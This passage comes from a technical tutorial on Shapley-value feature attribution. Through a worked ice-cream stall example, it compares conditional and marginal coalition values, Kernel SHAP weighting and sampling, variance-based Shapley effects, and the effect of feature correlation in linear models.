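The full coalition's value, m(N), is f(x) even when x is outside the support, the set of feature combinations that can occur. Suppose sunny, cold hours never happen, and the 10% of hours that used to be sunny and cold are now sunny and warm. The average prediction rises to 21. If we give the model a sunny, cold hour anyway, it returns 20. The average prediction over sunny, cold hours is undefined because there are none, but m(N) is still 20 because that is the output we want to explain.

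All sunny hours are now warm, so knowing only that it is sunny gives 40. All cold hours are dull, so knowing only that it is cold gives 0. The Shapley values are 19.5 for sunshine and −20.5 for cold, which add up to −1, the prediction of 20 minus the average of 21. Such large shares of opposite sign can look strange for a prediction that is almost average. The arithmetic is correct, but the 20 is the model's output for a cold, sunny hour, which could not have been in its training data. With more features, some smaller coalitions may also contain impossible combinations, and those have no model output to use instead.

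A method that learns the coalition values from data may get even the full coalition wrong. Jullum and colleagues describe one such method, which trains a single regression model to estimate m(S) for every coalition. If that model returned 38 for the coalition of both features at the stall, the shares would be 10.5 and 8.5, and adding them to the baseline would give 38.

We can correct this by replacing the estimate with f(x). The missing 2 is then split equally between the features, 1 each, which restores 11.5 and 9.5 if the other values are right. Computing the shares first and then dividing the shortfall evenly gives the same result when we calculate the Shapley values from all coalitions. Neither method corrects the estimates for coalitions between the empty and full ones, which we can't check and which may well be off by as much.

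### Shapley values from a regression

The two ends have a special role in Kernel SHAP, the general method that Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017. It finds the Shapley values by fitting a simple formula to the coalition values. The formula starts from φ_0 and adds a fixed amount φ_i for every feature i in the coalition. Real coalition values rarely follow such a formula exactly, so the method minimises the weighted sum of squared errors:

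Σ_S k(S) × [ m(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i in S} φ_i ]²

The weights are

k(S) = (n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

With these weights and all coalitions included, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent result in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee noticed the parallel while preparing their paper.

Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times less. Seldon's documentation explains that we learn most about a feature by hiding only that feature or by hiding all the others.

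The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match their values exactly. This means that φ_0 equals m(∅) and that φ_0 and the shares add up to f(x).

At the stall, only two coalitions have finite weights, sunshine alone and warmth alone, and their weights are equal. If we fix φ_0 at 19 and ignore the full coalition, shares of 17 and 15 fit both perfectly. These add up to 32, 11 more than the required total of 21. Subtracting the same amount, 5.5, from each share minimizes the squared errors and leaves 11.5 and 9.5.

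The empty and full coalitions need such extreme weights because, if all four coalitions had the same weight, the explanation would add up to 42.75 instead of 40. The shares would still be 11.5 and 9.5, but φ_0 would be 21.75.

A computer can't use an infinite weight directly. Aas and colleagues suggest a large constant instead, such as 10⁶, and Jullum and colleagues give the same figure. With 10⁶, φ_0 in the stall example would be about three millionths of an ice cream too high. A much larger constant would reduce this error, but extremely unequal weights can magnify rounding errors.

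The alternative is to build the two conditions into the calculation. Lundberg and Lee suggest using them to eliminate two of the unknowns. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling coalitions in pairs, sets the empty coalition to zero and gives the last feature what remains of the total after the other features' shares are subtracted. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* also imposes both conditions exactly.

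*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) derives a formula for the solution that works like the stall example. The formula first solves the regression without requiring the shares to add up to m(N) − m(∅), then removes the excess. When the calculation covers all coalitions, it subtracts the same amount from every feature's share. When it covers only a sample of coalitions, the amounts can differ because some features appear in the sample more often than others.

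### Sampling everything except the ends

Kernel SHAP usually evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. The default sample size in the shap library is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, or 2,104 for the 28-feature mortgage-default model.

*RelShap* (2026) describes the sampling method, which first draws a coalition size from 1 to n − 1 and then a coalition of that size. If it draws the same coalition again, it increases that coalition's weight. With ten features, about 39% of the draws have size 1 or 9, although only 20 of the 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor full have those sizes.

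The empty and full coalitions can't be sampled this way, because their infinite weights can't be converted into probabilities. Covert and Lee give them a probability of zero and evaluate each separately. Aas and colleagues add them after sampling, with a large constant as their weight, and shapr always includes them.

As a result, the shares add up to the prediction however small the sample is, apart from the tiny error from using a constant. This doesn't show that the individual shares are accurate, because the method forces the sum to be right and the division among the features still depends on the sampled coalitions.

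Sampling also causes errors. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times with different samples. The results varied from run to run, but their average was almost exactly right. They also derived a version of the method that is provably right on average, but its results varied considerably more, so they recommend the original.

Researchers have found that estimates converge faster when each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the coalition of all the features it lacks. The empty and full coalitions are one such pair. Jullum and colleagues report that combining this pairing with corrected weights for the sampled coalitions matched the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

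The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes all coalitions and has no extra penalty or selection step. Since version 0.47, the shap library's kernel explainer has by default selected ten features to explain a prediction. The other features get zero, so the values of the ten selected features must add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline.

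## How much of a prediction does partial information recover?

If we know only that it is sunny at the ice-cream stall, we expect the model to predict 36 sales, and we can use that number as a guess at its output. Across all hours, guesses based on sunshine alone are good, accounting for 88% of the variance in the predictions. For a single hour, though, such a guess can be much worse than the one we would make knowing nothing.

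### The best guess under squared error

Suppose a rule g guesses the model's output using only the features in S. It can be any rule that gives the same guess to all cases that agree on those features. The conditional expectation m(S) is one such rule if we recalculate it for each case. We can split the error of g into two parts:

f(X) − g = [f(X) − m(S)] + [m(S) − g]

Squaring both sides and averaging over all cases gives

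E[(f(X) − g)²] = E[(f(X) − m(S))²] + E[(m(S) − g)²]

plus twice the average product of the two brackets, which is zero. To see why, take all the cases that share one set of known values. Within this group m(S) and g are constants, so the second bracket is constant too. The first bracket averages to zero, because m(S) is the group's mean output. The product therefore averages to zero in every group, and so it does overall.

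The rule g now appears only in the last term, which is never negative and is zero when g equals m(S), so no rule based on the same features has a lower average squared error than m(S). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, give this proof and a similar one for classifiers, which measures error by the divergence between two sets of probabilities. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, describe the result geometrically: m(S) is the function of the known features closest to f(X), just as the foot of a perpendicular is the closest point on a plane.

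At the stall, the best guesses from sunshine are 36 for sunny hours and 2 for dull ones, with an average squared error of 40. The marginal definition gives 30 and 5, with an average squared error of 62.5. The extra 22.5 is the average squared distance between the two sets of values. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional expectations partly because a poorer substitute for f can exaggerate the harm done by a missing feature. Their argument is sound if we want the best guess at the output, but people who favour the marginal definition usually have a different goal.

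### Recovered and unrecovered variance

The average of m(S) over all cases equals the average prediction, because group means weighted by group size average to the overall mean. The coalition value v(S) therefore averages to zero. For sunshine, it is +17 in half of the hours and −17 in the other half. Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so they also average to zero, and we can't measure a feature's overall importance by its mean Shapley value. Marginal coalition values don't always average to zero when features are dependent. For example, the marginal guesses of 30 and 5 average 17.5, 1.5 below the average prediction.

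A similar rule connects coalitions of different sizes. If T contains every feature in S and some others, then

m(S) = E[m(T) | X_S]

For sunny hours, 36 is the average of 40 and 20, weighted by how often sunny hours are warm or cold. Removing features in several steps therefore gives the same result as removing them all at once. For models that output probabilities or expected values, Covert and colleagues prove in their survey of explanation methods that the conditional expectation is the only way of removing features that obeys the laws of probability under a given data distribution. Replacing unknown features with fixed defaults also obeys these laws, but only for an imaginary population in which the features always have those default values.

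Anyone who knows the features in T can still make the guess based on S, so the average squared error never rises as a coalition grows. We can also find out how far it falls. If g is simply the average prediction, the earlier equation becomes

Var f = E[v(S)²] + E[(f(X) − m(S))²]

The left side is the variance of the predictions. The first term on the right is the part the coalition recovers, and the last term is the part it doesn't.

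| Known features | Recovered variance | Unrecovered variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 329 | 18.1 |
| Warmth | 225 | 104 | 10.2 |
| Sunshine | 289 | 40 | 6.3 |
| Both | 329 | 0 | 0 |

The typical error, measured in ice creams, is the square root of the unrecovered variance. Sunshine alone recovers 88% of the variance, and warmth alone recovers 68%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the two features carry much of the same information.

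### Single predictions

The split holds only on average. For individual hours, the coalition values look quite different:

| Hour | Probability | Sunshine alone | Warmth alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, warm | 0.4 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| Sunny, cold | 0.1 | 17 | −15 | 1 |
| Dull, warm | 0.1 | −17 | 15 | −9 |
| Dull, cold | 0.4 | −17 | −15 | −19 |

In a sunny, warm hour, the prediction is 21 above average. Sunshine alone recovers 17/21 of this deviation, or 81%, and warmth alone recovers 15/21, or 71%. The two shares add up to more than 100%.

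In a sunny, cold hour, the model predicts 20 sales, 1 above the average of 19. If we know only that it is sunny, we expect 36 sales and miss by 16, and if we know only that it is cold, we expect 4 and again miss by 16. If we know neither and guess the average, we miss by only 1. The Shapley values are 16.5 for sunshine and −15.5 for cold. The prediction is ordinary and the weather is unusual, but on a chart these values would look like the explanation of an extreme prediction. The impossible sunny, cold hour in the previous section had similar shares, but here the combination occurs in a tenth of all hours.

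This overshooting is consistent with the average guarantee because learning whether it is sunny improves the guess in the other 90% of hours. The guarantee also limits how often large misses can happen. If guesses based on sunshine missed by 16 or more in over 16% of hours, those misses alone would raise the average squared error above 40.

The ratio v(S)/v(N) is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of one prediction a coalition recovers. For the sunny, cold hour, it is 17 for sunshine and −15 for cold, and neither value makes sense as a share. The distance between m(S) and f(x), in the model's units, is easier to interpret.

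### Redundancy and interaction

With two features, we can measure the overlap in a single prediction by the interaction that Štrumbelj and Kononenko split equally between features:

v(N) − v({1}) − v({2})

For the sunny, warm hour it is 21 − 17 − 15 = −11. With more features, we can calculate the interaction of features i and j when a coalition T of other features is already known:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

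Gevaert and Saeys call this a discrete derivative and extend it to groups of any size.

As with "1 OR 1", the negative term means that the two features together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. This redundancy arises because each value already includes some of the extra sales we expect from the other feature.

The sign of the interaction alone, however, does not show whether features are redundant. In a dull, cold hour the interaction is −19 + 17 + 15 = +13, yet the features are just as redundant. Separately they lower the expectation by 17 and 15, but together they lower it by only 19. When both features push the expectation in the same direction, an interaction in the opposite direction indicates redundancy. Every coalition value averages to zero over the data, so the interaction does too, and negative interactions in some cases must be offset by positive ones in others.

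A negative term can result from correlation between two features, even when they reinforce each other in the model's formula. In the stall's model, warmth adds 20 sales when it is sunny and only 10 when it is dull, but the term is negative because sunshine and warmth usually occur together. The marginal definition ignores this correlation and gives +4 for the same hour.

Features can also be complementary. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two fair coins match and 0 if they don't. Seeing one coin leaves the expected output at 1/2, so each coin alone has value 0 and recovers none of the variance. Testing the coins separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though together they recover all of the variance. When the coins match, v(N) is 1/2, the interaction is +1/2, and each coin gets 1/4.

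Richman and Wüthrich found a clear case of redundancy in about 678,000 French car insurance records. Their model predicts how often drivers make claims, and its nine features include the local population density and an area code that closely follows it. For each feature, they estimated the model's expected prediction given the other eight, then compared the error with the full model's on policies held back from training. Leaving out density raised the error by 0.04%, and leaving out the area code lowered it by 0.01%, so the model seemed able to do without either one.

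Richman and Wüthrich then added the features one at a time, with density and area code last. Density reduced the error by 0.25% when added before area code, and area code reduced it by 0.21% when added before density. Both reductions are larger than those from vehicle power (0.11%) and fuel type (0.09%), even though they added those features earlier. The model needs one of the two features but hardly benefits from having both.

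### A feature that determines the others

Redundancy is greatest when one feature determines all the others. If feature 1 does this, all cases with the value x₁ have the same feature vector. There is only one output to average, so m({1}) = f(x) and v({1}) = v(N). This holds for every prediction, so the unrecovered variance is zero.

Suppose half of the stall's hours are sunny and warm and the other half are dull and cold. The average prediction is then 20. For a sunny, warm hour, sunshine alone, warmth alone and both together are each worth 20. The interaction is −20, and each feature gets 10.

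Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a more extreme example, the function 1,000,000x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. The formula gives x₁ a far larger weight, and x₁ also varies far more, yet the two inputs get equal importance. They consider this reasonable because knowing either input is enough to calculate the output. However, this equality applies only to the information each input provides, since changing x₂ alone would barely change the output.

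Sometimes only one of two features determines the other. For example, a full postcode fixes the city, but most cities have many postcodes. Suppose a model uses only the postcode (feature 1) and the city (feature 2). The postcode recovers the whole prediction by itself, so the city adds nothing if we learn it second. If we learn the city first, it adds v({2}). Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, v({2})/2, so it still receives half of what it would recover alone. The postcode gets the rest, v(N) − v({2})/2.

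### Predictions and outcomes

Recovering a prediction is different from recovering the outcome Y that the model tries to predict, such as actual sales. The two are closely related if the model is ideal, meaning that f(X) = E[Y | X]. The rule for coalitions of different sizes then gives

m(S) = E[E[Y | X] | X_S] = E[Y | X_S]

This is why retraining an exact model on S alone gives the same value as conditioning. Covert and colleagues prove the same for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities. An ideal model's coalition values therefore also describe the world, so the 17 for sunshine is the amount by which average sales in sunny hours exceed average sales overall.

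In their survey they concede that this assumption "rarely holds in practice". They defend the interpretation as an approximation, because training usually pushes models towards the ideal. For a biased model, the relation becomes

m(S) = E[Y | X_S] − E[Y − f(X) | X_S]

The last term is the model's average shortfall among cases with the known values. Suppose average sales in sunny, cold hours are 30, but the model predicts 20. Average sales over all sunny hours are then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38, which is what an ideal model trained on sunshine alone would predict. We need this number to learn about ice-cream sales, but to explain the model we need the conditional expectation m({1}), which is still 36.

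Errors can also cancel. Suppose 80% of sunny hours are warm, and true average sales are 40 in sunny, warm hours and 20 in sunny, cold ones. A model that predicts 41 and 16 is wrong in both cases, but its average for sunny hours is 36, the same as the true average. Checking a model's averages against real outcomes for small coalitions can therefore reveal bias but can't rule it out.

Retraining can also fail because the chosen type of model can't represent the conditional average. Suppose a linear model returns feature 2, and the average of feature 2 at any value of feature 1 is the square of that value. Then m({1}) = x₁², but a linear model retrained on feature 1 can produce only a straight line, no matter how much data it has. Richman and Wüthrich make a similar point about generalised linear models, which are common in insurance. Removing a feature from one by conditioning may produce a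 function that is not a generalised linear model.

Even an ideal model can't predict chance variation in the outcome. If actual sales vary around the stall's predictions with a variance of 100, their total variance is 429. Sunshine then accounts for 289/429, or 67%, of the variance in sales, compared with 88% of the variance in predictions. The difference is much larger for the French insurance model. Its nine features together recover every prediction exactly, as the full coalition always does, but they help very little in predicting whether a driver will make a claim. On the policies held back from training, ignoring all nine and using the same average for everyone raises the error measure by only 6.7%.

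### Importance across all predictions

Recovered variance is zero for the empty coalition and Var f for the full one, so it defines its own cooperative game. The Shapley values of this game measure each feature's importance across all predictions. Art Owen proposed them in 2014 for computer simulations with independent inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) named them Shapley effects and studied them for dependent inputs.

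At the stall, sunshine recovers 289 if we learn it first and 329 − 225 = 104 if we learn it second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 196.5. Warmth recovers 225 if we learn it first and 329 − 289 = 40 if we learn it second, so its effect is 132.5. The two effects add up to 329.

Older measures, called Sobol' indices, each use only one of these figures. An input's first-order effect is the variance it recovers alone, and its total effect is what it adds after all the others. Owen and Prieur show that, for independent inputs, the Shapley effect is at least the first-order effect and at most the total effect. At the stall, dependence reverses this order. The first-order effects add up to 514 and the total effects to 144, and neither sum matches the variance of 329. Song and colleagues found that, with dependent inputs, the two measures can mislead even when used together.

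A Shapley effect is never negative, because learning another feature never reduces the recovered variance. Owen and Prieur contrast this with an earlier method for dependent inputs, which splits the function into one part for each group of inputs. That method can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function ignores. The method's conditions also fail for correlated normal variables and for data in which some combinations of input values never occur.

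We can also calculate Shapley effects from the explanations of single predictions. The error f(X) − m(S) is uncorrelated with v(S), by the same argument that removed the product of brackets above, so

E[v(S) × v(N)] = E[v(S)²]

A feature's Shapley effect is therefore its Shapley value for one case multiplied by that prediction's distance from the average, averaged over all cases. For sunshine this gives

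0.4 × 11.5 × 21 + 0.1 × 16.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20.5) × (−9) + 0.4 × (−10.5) × (−19) = 196.5

Sunny, cold hours contribute 1.65 to this total, or less than 1%, because their predictions are almost average. Many charts instead rank features by mean absolute Shapley value, which is 12.5 for sunshine. Sunny, cold hours contribute 13% of that, so overshooting affects such charts much more than it affects Shapley effects.

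*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* defines a coalition's worth as the negative of the variance it leaves unrecovered, and provides confidence intervals for the resulting importances. In the stall example, the worths are −329 with no features, −104 with warmth, −40 with sunshine and 0 with both. Each is the recovered variance minus 329. Importances depend only on differences between worths, so they are still 196.5 for sunshine and 132.5 for warmth. A feature's importance is zero only if learning it never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known.

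Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019), in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, measured interactions globally by extending Shapley effects to groups of inputs, using a formula by a different Owen, the game theorist Guillermo Owen. For the stall's two features, the interaction is 329 − 289 − 225 = −185. Recovered variance can't be negative, so a negative interaction here always indicates redundancy.

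Covert and colleagues developed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) to measure how well features recover the outcome. SAGE values a coalition by how much the coalition reduces the model's error in predicting Y, compared with using the average prediction for every case. With squared error, SAGE values equal Shapley effects for an ideal model but can be very different for a bad one. If actual sales averaged 19 in every kind of weather, any information about the weather would make the model's predictions less accurate. The Shapley effects would still be 196.5 and 132.5, because they depend only on the predictions, but the SAGE values would be −196.5 and −132.5.

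## How does correlation between features change the values?

At the ice-cream stall, the conditional value of sunshine includes some of the extra sales we expect from warmth, because sunny hours are usually warm. The marginal coalition value leaves this out. It fixes the features in S at their values in x, draws the others from all cases instead of only the matching ones, and subtracts the average prediction:

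v_marg(S) = Σ_u f(x_S, u) × P(X_U = u) − E[f(X)]

The conditional value uses P(X_U = u | X_S = x_S) in place of P(X_U = u). These probabilities are equal when the unknown features are independent of the known ones, so the two definitions give every coalition the same value if all the features are independent of each other. For a particular model, the definitions can also agree when the features are dependent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that they agree only under independence, which is true if they have to agree for every possible model.

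*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal version "interventional" because it describes what happens if someone sets the known features by hand without changing the others. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used method for tree models, compute this version by default.

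The marginal definition removes only the dependence between known and unknown features. Janzing and colleagues stress that the unknown features still depend on each other. Suppose the stall's model also used whether it is a school holiday, and we knew only that. We would still draw sunshine and warmth as a pair, so 40% of the draws would be sunny and warm, compared with 25% if we drew them separately. For the same reason, both definitions start from the true average of 19 sales, rather than the 17.5 we would get if sunshine and warmth were independent.

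### The stall under both definitions

For a sunny, warm hour, the marginal definition gives expected outputs of 30 for sunshine alone and 25 for warmth alone. Subtracting 19 from each gives marginal values of 11 and 6.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(sunny) | 11 | 17 |
| v(warm) | 6 | 15 |
| v(both) | 21 | 21 |
| Interaction | +4 | −11 |
| Shapley value of sunshine | 13 | 11.5 |
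| Shapley value of warmth | 8 | 9.5 |

The interaction changes sign because correlation raises the value of each feature alone but not the value of both together. Learning that it is sunny raises the probability of warmth from 0.5 to 0.8, and warmth is worth 20 sales when it is sunny, so sunshine's value rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6. Learning that it is warm raises the probability of sunshine by the same 0.3, and sunshine is worth 30 sales when it is warm, so warmth's value rises by 0.3 × 30 = 9. The interaction therefore falls by 6 + 9 = 15, from +4 to −11.

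Only part of the +4 interaction comes from the model's formula. If sunshine and warmth were independent, the interaction would be +2.5. The other 1.5 is the difference between the two averages, 19 and 17.5.

The Shapley values change much less than the coalition values. Correlation raises sunshine's contribution by 6 when we learn it first and lowers it by 9 when we learn it second, because warmth has already received credit for the sunshine it led us to expect. Each order has weight 1/2, so sunshine's share changes by (6 − 9)/2 = −1.5, and warmth's changes by +1.5. In general, if correlation raises the value of feature 1 alone by d₁ and that of feature 2 alone by d₂, then feature 1's share changes by (d₁ − d₂)/2 and feature 2's by the opposite amount.

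In a sunny, cold hour, d₁ is still 6, but d₂ is −6 because cold makes sunshine less likely. Sunshine's share therefore rises by 6, and cold's falls by 6.

| Hour | Sunshine, marginal | Sunshine, conditional | Warmth, marginal | Warmth, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, warm | 13 | 11.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Sunny, cold | 10.5 | 16.5 | −9.5 | −15.5 |
| Dull, warm | −14.5 | −20.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Dull, cold | −12 | −10.5 | −7 | −8.5 |

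The gap between the two shares shrinks from 5 to 2 in the 80% of hours with a common combination of weather, and grows from 20 to 32 in the other 20%.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_n x_n

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

m(S) = b + Σ_{i in S} β_i x_i + Σ_{j in U} β_j E[X_j | X_S = x_S]

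One shortcut is to run the model once with every unknown feature set to its conditional mean. Aas and colleagues point out that this can save a lot of simulation, because the single run replaces an average over many. The shortcut fails for models with curves or interactions. The stall's predictions follow the formula 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₁x₂, whose last term is an interaction. When neither feature is known, both means are 0.5 and the shortcut gives 17.5 instead of the correct average, 19.

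If the features are independent, the conditional means are just the ordinary means. Learning feature i then replaces β_i E[X_i] with β_i x_i and changes nothing else, whatever we already know, so

φ_i = β_i (x_i − E[X_i])

The marginal definition gives this answer for every linear model, however strongly the features are correlated. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that the formula holds separately for each output of a linear model with several outputs. They assume that the features are Gaussian (normally distributed), but the argument works for any independent features.

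For a linear model, only the conditional means matter, so the two definitions can agree even when the features are dependent. For example, suppose a point is equally likely to be one step north, south, east or west of the origin. Its coordinates are dependent, because if one is nonzero, the other must be zero. But each coordinate has mean zero whatever the other's value, so every linear model of the two has the same coalition values under both definitions.

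For Gaussian features, there is an exact formula for the conditional means. Let μ hold the means of the features and let Σ be their covariance matrix, a table that shows how strongly each pair of features varies together. Then

E[X_U | X_S = x_S] = μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

Here Σ_US is the part of the table that links unknown features to known ones, and Σ_SS is the part that covers only the known features. The inverse of Σ_SS prevents us from counting overlapping evidence twice. For example, suppose three features have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. If one feature is 1, we expect another to be 0.8. If two features are 1, we expect the third to be about 0.89, not 1.6, because most of the evidence from the second known feature overlaps with the first.

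### Two correlated features

With two Gaussian features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula reduces to E[X₂ | x₁] = ρx₁. Correlation therefore raises the value of feature 1 alone by d₁ = ρβ₂x₁ and that of feature 2 alone by d₂ = ρβ₁x₂. Taking half the difference, as at the stall, gives

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive the same formulas for a model that combines a gene with the state of a patient's disease. For weights of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8, they give the following shares:

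| x₁, x₂ | Marginal φ₁, φ₂ | Conditional φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1.6, 1.4 |
| 1, −1 | 2, −1 | 3.2, −2.2 |
| 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.8, 1.8 |

In the first row, correlation evens out the credit, and in the second it widens the gap. The gap can widen even when both features are above average. For the values 3 and 1, the marginal shares are 6 and 1, and the conditional shares are 6.4 and 0.6.

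In the third row, the two changes cancel, so the Shapley values are the same under both definitions. The coalition values still differ, since feature 1 alone is worth 4 under the marginal definition and 5.6 under the conditional one. Different coalition functions can therefore give the same Shapley values.

The last row may be the most surprising, because feature 1 is exactly average and still gets −0.8. If we learn feature 1 first, the expected output doesn't change. If we learn feature 2 first, we expect feature 1 to be 0.8, and finding that it is 0 lowers the expected output by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The average change over the two orders is −0.8.

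When features are correlated, a feature's conditional share depends on the values of other features, even in a linear model, which has no interactions. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows this for suppressors, features that don't predict the outcome by themselves but help a model cancel noise in another feature. If the two are correlated, the suppressor's conditional share also depends on the other feature's value.

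Averaged over all cases in this example, the two features are closer in importance under the conditional definition than under the marginal one. The mean absolute Shapley values are 1.6 and 0.8 under the marginal definition, and about 1.5 and 1.2 under the conditional one. A chart of overall importance would show one feature as twice as important as the other using marginal values, but only about 20% more important using conditional values.

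Van de Wiel and colleagues found a similar shift in a simulation with four features. The outcome depended on a gene and on the square of a disease state, which had a correlation of about 0.82 with the gene. Their fitted model explained 88% of the variance. Under the marginal definition, the disease state accounted for 66 percentage points of this and the gene for 11, compared with 50 and 25 under the conditional definition.

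In their simulation the gene influences the disease and not the other way round, so they average only over orders in which we learn the gene first. This raises the gene's credit to 48 points and lowers the disease's to 26. The conditional coalition values don't change, only the set of orders. In the two-feature example with both values equal to 1, learning feature 1 first would give it a share of 2.8 and feature 2 a share of 0.2.

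### Three features

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with Gaussian features and all three feature values equal to 1. They compared independent features, correlation between features 2 and 3 only, and correlation among all three. With independent features, the shares were 1, 2 and 3, the same as under the marginal definition. Correlation split the weights among the correlated features.

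The Gaussian formula gives the exact shares for a correlation of 0.8:

| Correlated features | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| All three | 1.84 | 2 | 2.16 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the shares of the correlated features become equal. This pattern depends on the feature values, which are all 1 in the case that Chen and colleagues explain. If x₃ were −1 and only features 2 and 3 were correlated, their shares would move apart, from 2 and −3 to 4 and −5.

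They also found that stronger correlation makes estimates from a sample of coalitions converge more slowly. When the features are independent, feature 3 adds 3 to the value of every coalition, so any sample gives the exact answer. When features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8, feature 3 adds 4.6 if we learn it before feature 2 and 0.6 if we learn it after, so the estimate depends on how often each order appears in the sample.

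### How much correlation matters in practice

Aas and colleagues compared marginal estimates with the true conditional Shapley values in a simulation with three equally correlated Gaussian features and a linear model. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, the marginal estimates were less accurate than those of every method that tried to account for dependence. This low threshold seems plausible because each training set had 2,000 cases. With that many, the typical error in an estimated correlation is only about 0.02, so even a weak correlation is worth estimating if we want the conditional values.

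They also compared the two definitions on real bank customers, using their 28-feature mortgage-default model. The estimates agreed closely for two features that were almost independent of the rest, one describing transfers into the checking account and the other describing savings. The estimates were very different for the highest checking-account balance, which depends strongly on many other features. For one customer, a group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group under the conditional definition, but lowered it more than any other under the marginal one. Nobody knows the true conditional values for these customers, so estimation error may explain some of the difference.

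### Fast computation for linear models

Even with the Gaussian formula, nearly all of a linear model's 2^n coalitions require inverting a matrix. Doing this again for every prediction would be very slow. Chen and colleagues avoid the repetition by separating the parts of the calculation that depend on x from those that don't. The inverted matrices depend only on the covariances, so we can average them over all coalitions before looking at any particular case. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) simplifies the result to

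φ_i = βᵀ D_i (x − μ)

Here D_i is an n × n matrix, and βᵀ is the weights written as a row. For two features with a correlation of 0.8, D₁ has the rows (1, −0.4) and (0.4, 0). With weights of 2 and 1, this gives φ₁ = 2(x₁ − 0.4x₂) + 0.4x₁, which is 1.6 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

Computing the tables still takes exponential time, but we compute them only once, and each explanation afterwards takes a few matrix multiplications. The tables don't depend on the weights, so we can reuse them for another linear model with the same features.

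With many features, even one pass over all coalitions is impossible, but we can estimate the tables from a sample. Chen and colleagues report that this converges much faster than sampling separately for each prediction. For a dataset with 1,000 genes, estimating the tables from 1,000 samples still took them six hours on a 2018 laptop.

With some patterns of correlation, the computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) derives a formula for linear models whose Gaussian features form blocks, with equal correlations inside each block and none between blocks. Real data rarely has this pattern, but when it does, features in the same block are interchangeable as evidence about each other, so the formula needs one term for each coalition size instead of one for each coalition. With 28 features, that means 28 terms instead of more than 268 million.

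*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) estimates m(S) without requiring Gaussian features or a linear model. For each coalition, it fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from the known features alone, and uses the regression's prediction for x as the estimate of m(S). The shapr package can do this too, but it fits the regressions separately. Aanes combines them into one very large system of equations. Because the regressions don't affect each other, most of the system's entries are zero, and software for sparse systems can solve it quickly.

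Aanes offers two approximate versions and an exact one. One approximation keeps all the features in every regression but adds a very large penalty that forces the weights of the unknown features almost to zero. The exact version drops those features, and Aanes recommends it because it has no settings to tune and is about as fast as the others.

| Data | Features | Exact version | shapr, all coalitions | shapr, sampling until stable |
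|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 11 | 3.7 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Life expectancy | 16 | 1.1 minutes | 131 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Simulated | 21 | 2.2 minutes | not run | 6.5 seconds |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aanes, whose code used one processor core while shapr used several. For life expectancy, shapr stopped after 2,744 of the 65,536 coalitions, with a typical error of 0.038 years, compared with a few millionths of a year for the exact version. In the simulation, 200 of about two million coalitions were enough for an accurate answer. Memory is the main limit, and Aanes's 64-gigabyte computer ran out above about 21 features.

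These tests show that the method is fast, but all three used predictions from linear models, so they don't show that linear regressions estimate the conditional values well for complicated models. A regression without an interaction term can't reproduce even the stall's four predictions. Fitted to both features, it gives 24 sales for a sunny, cold hour, while the model predicts 20.

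## Should a feature that the model ignores receive credit?

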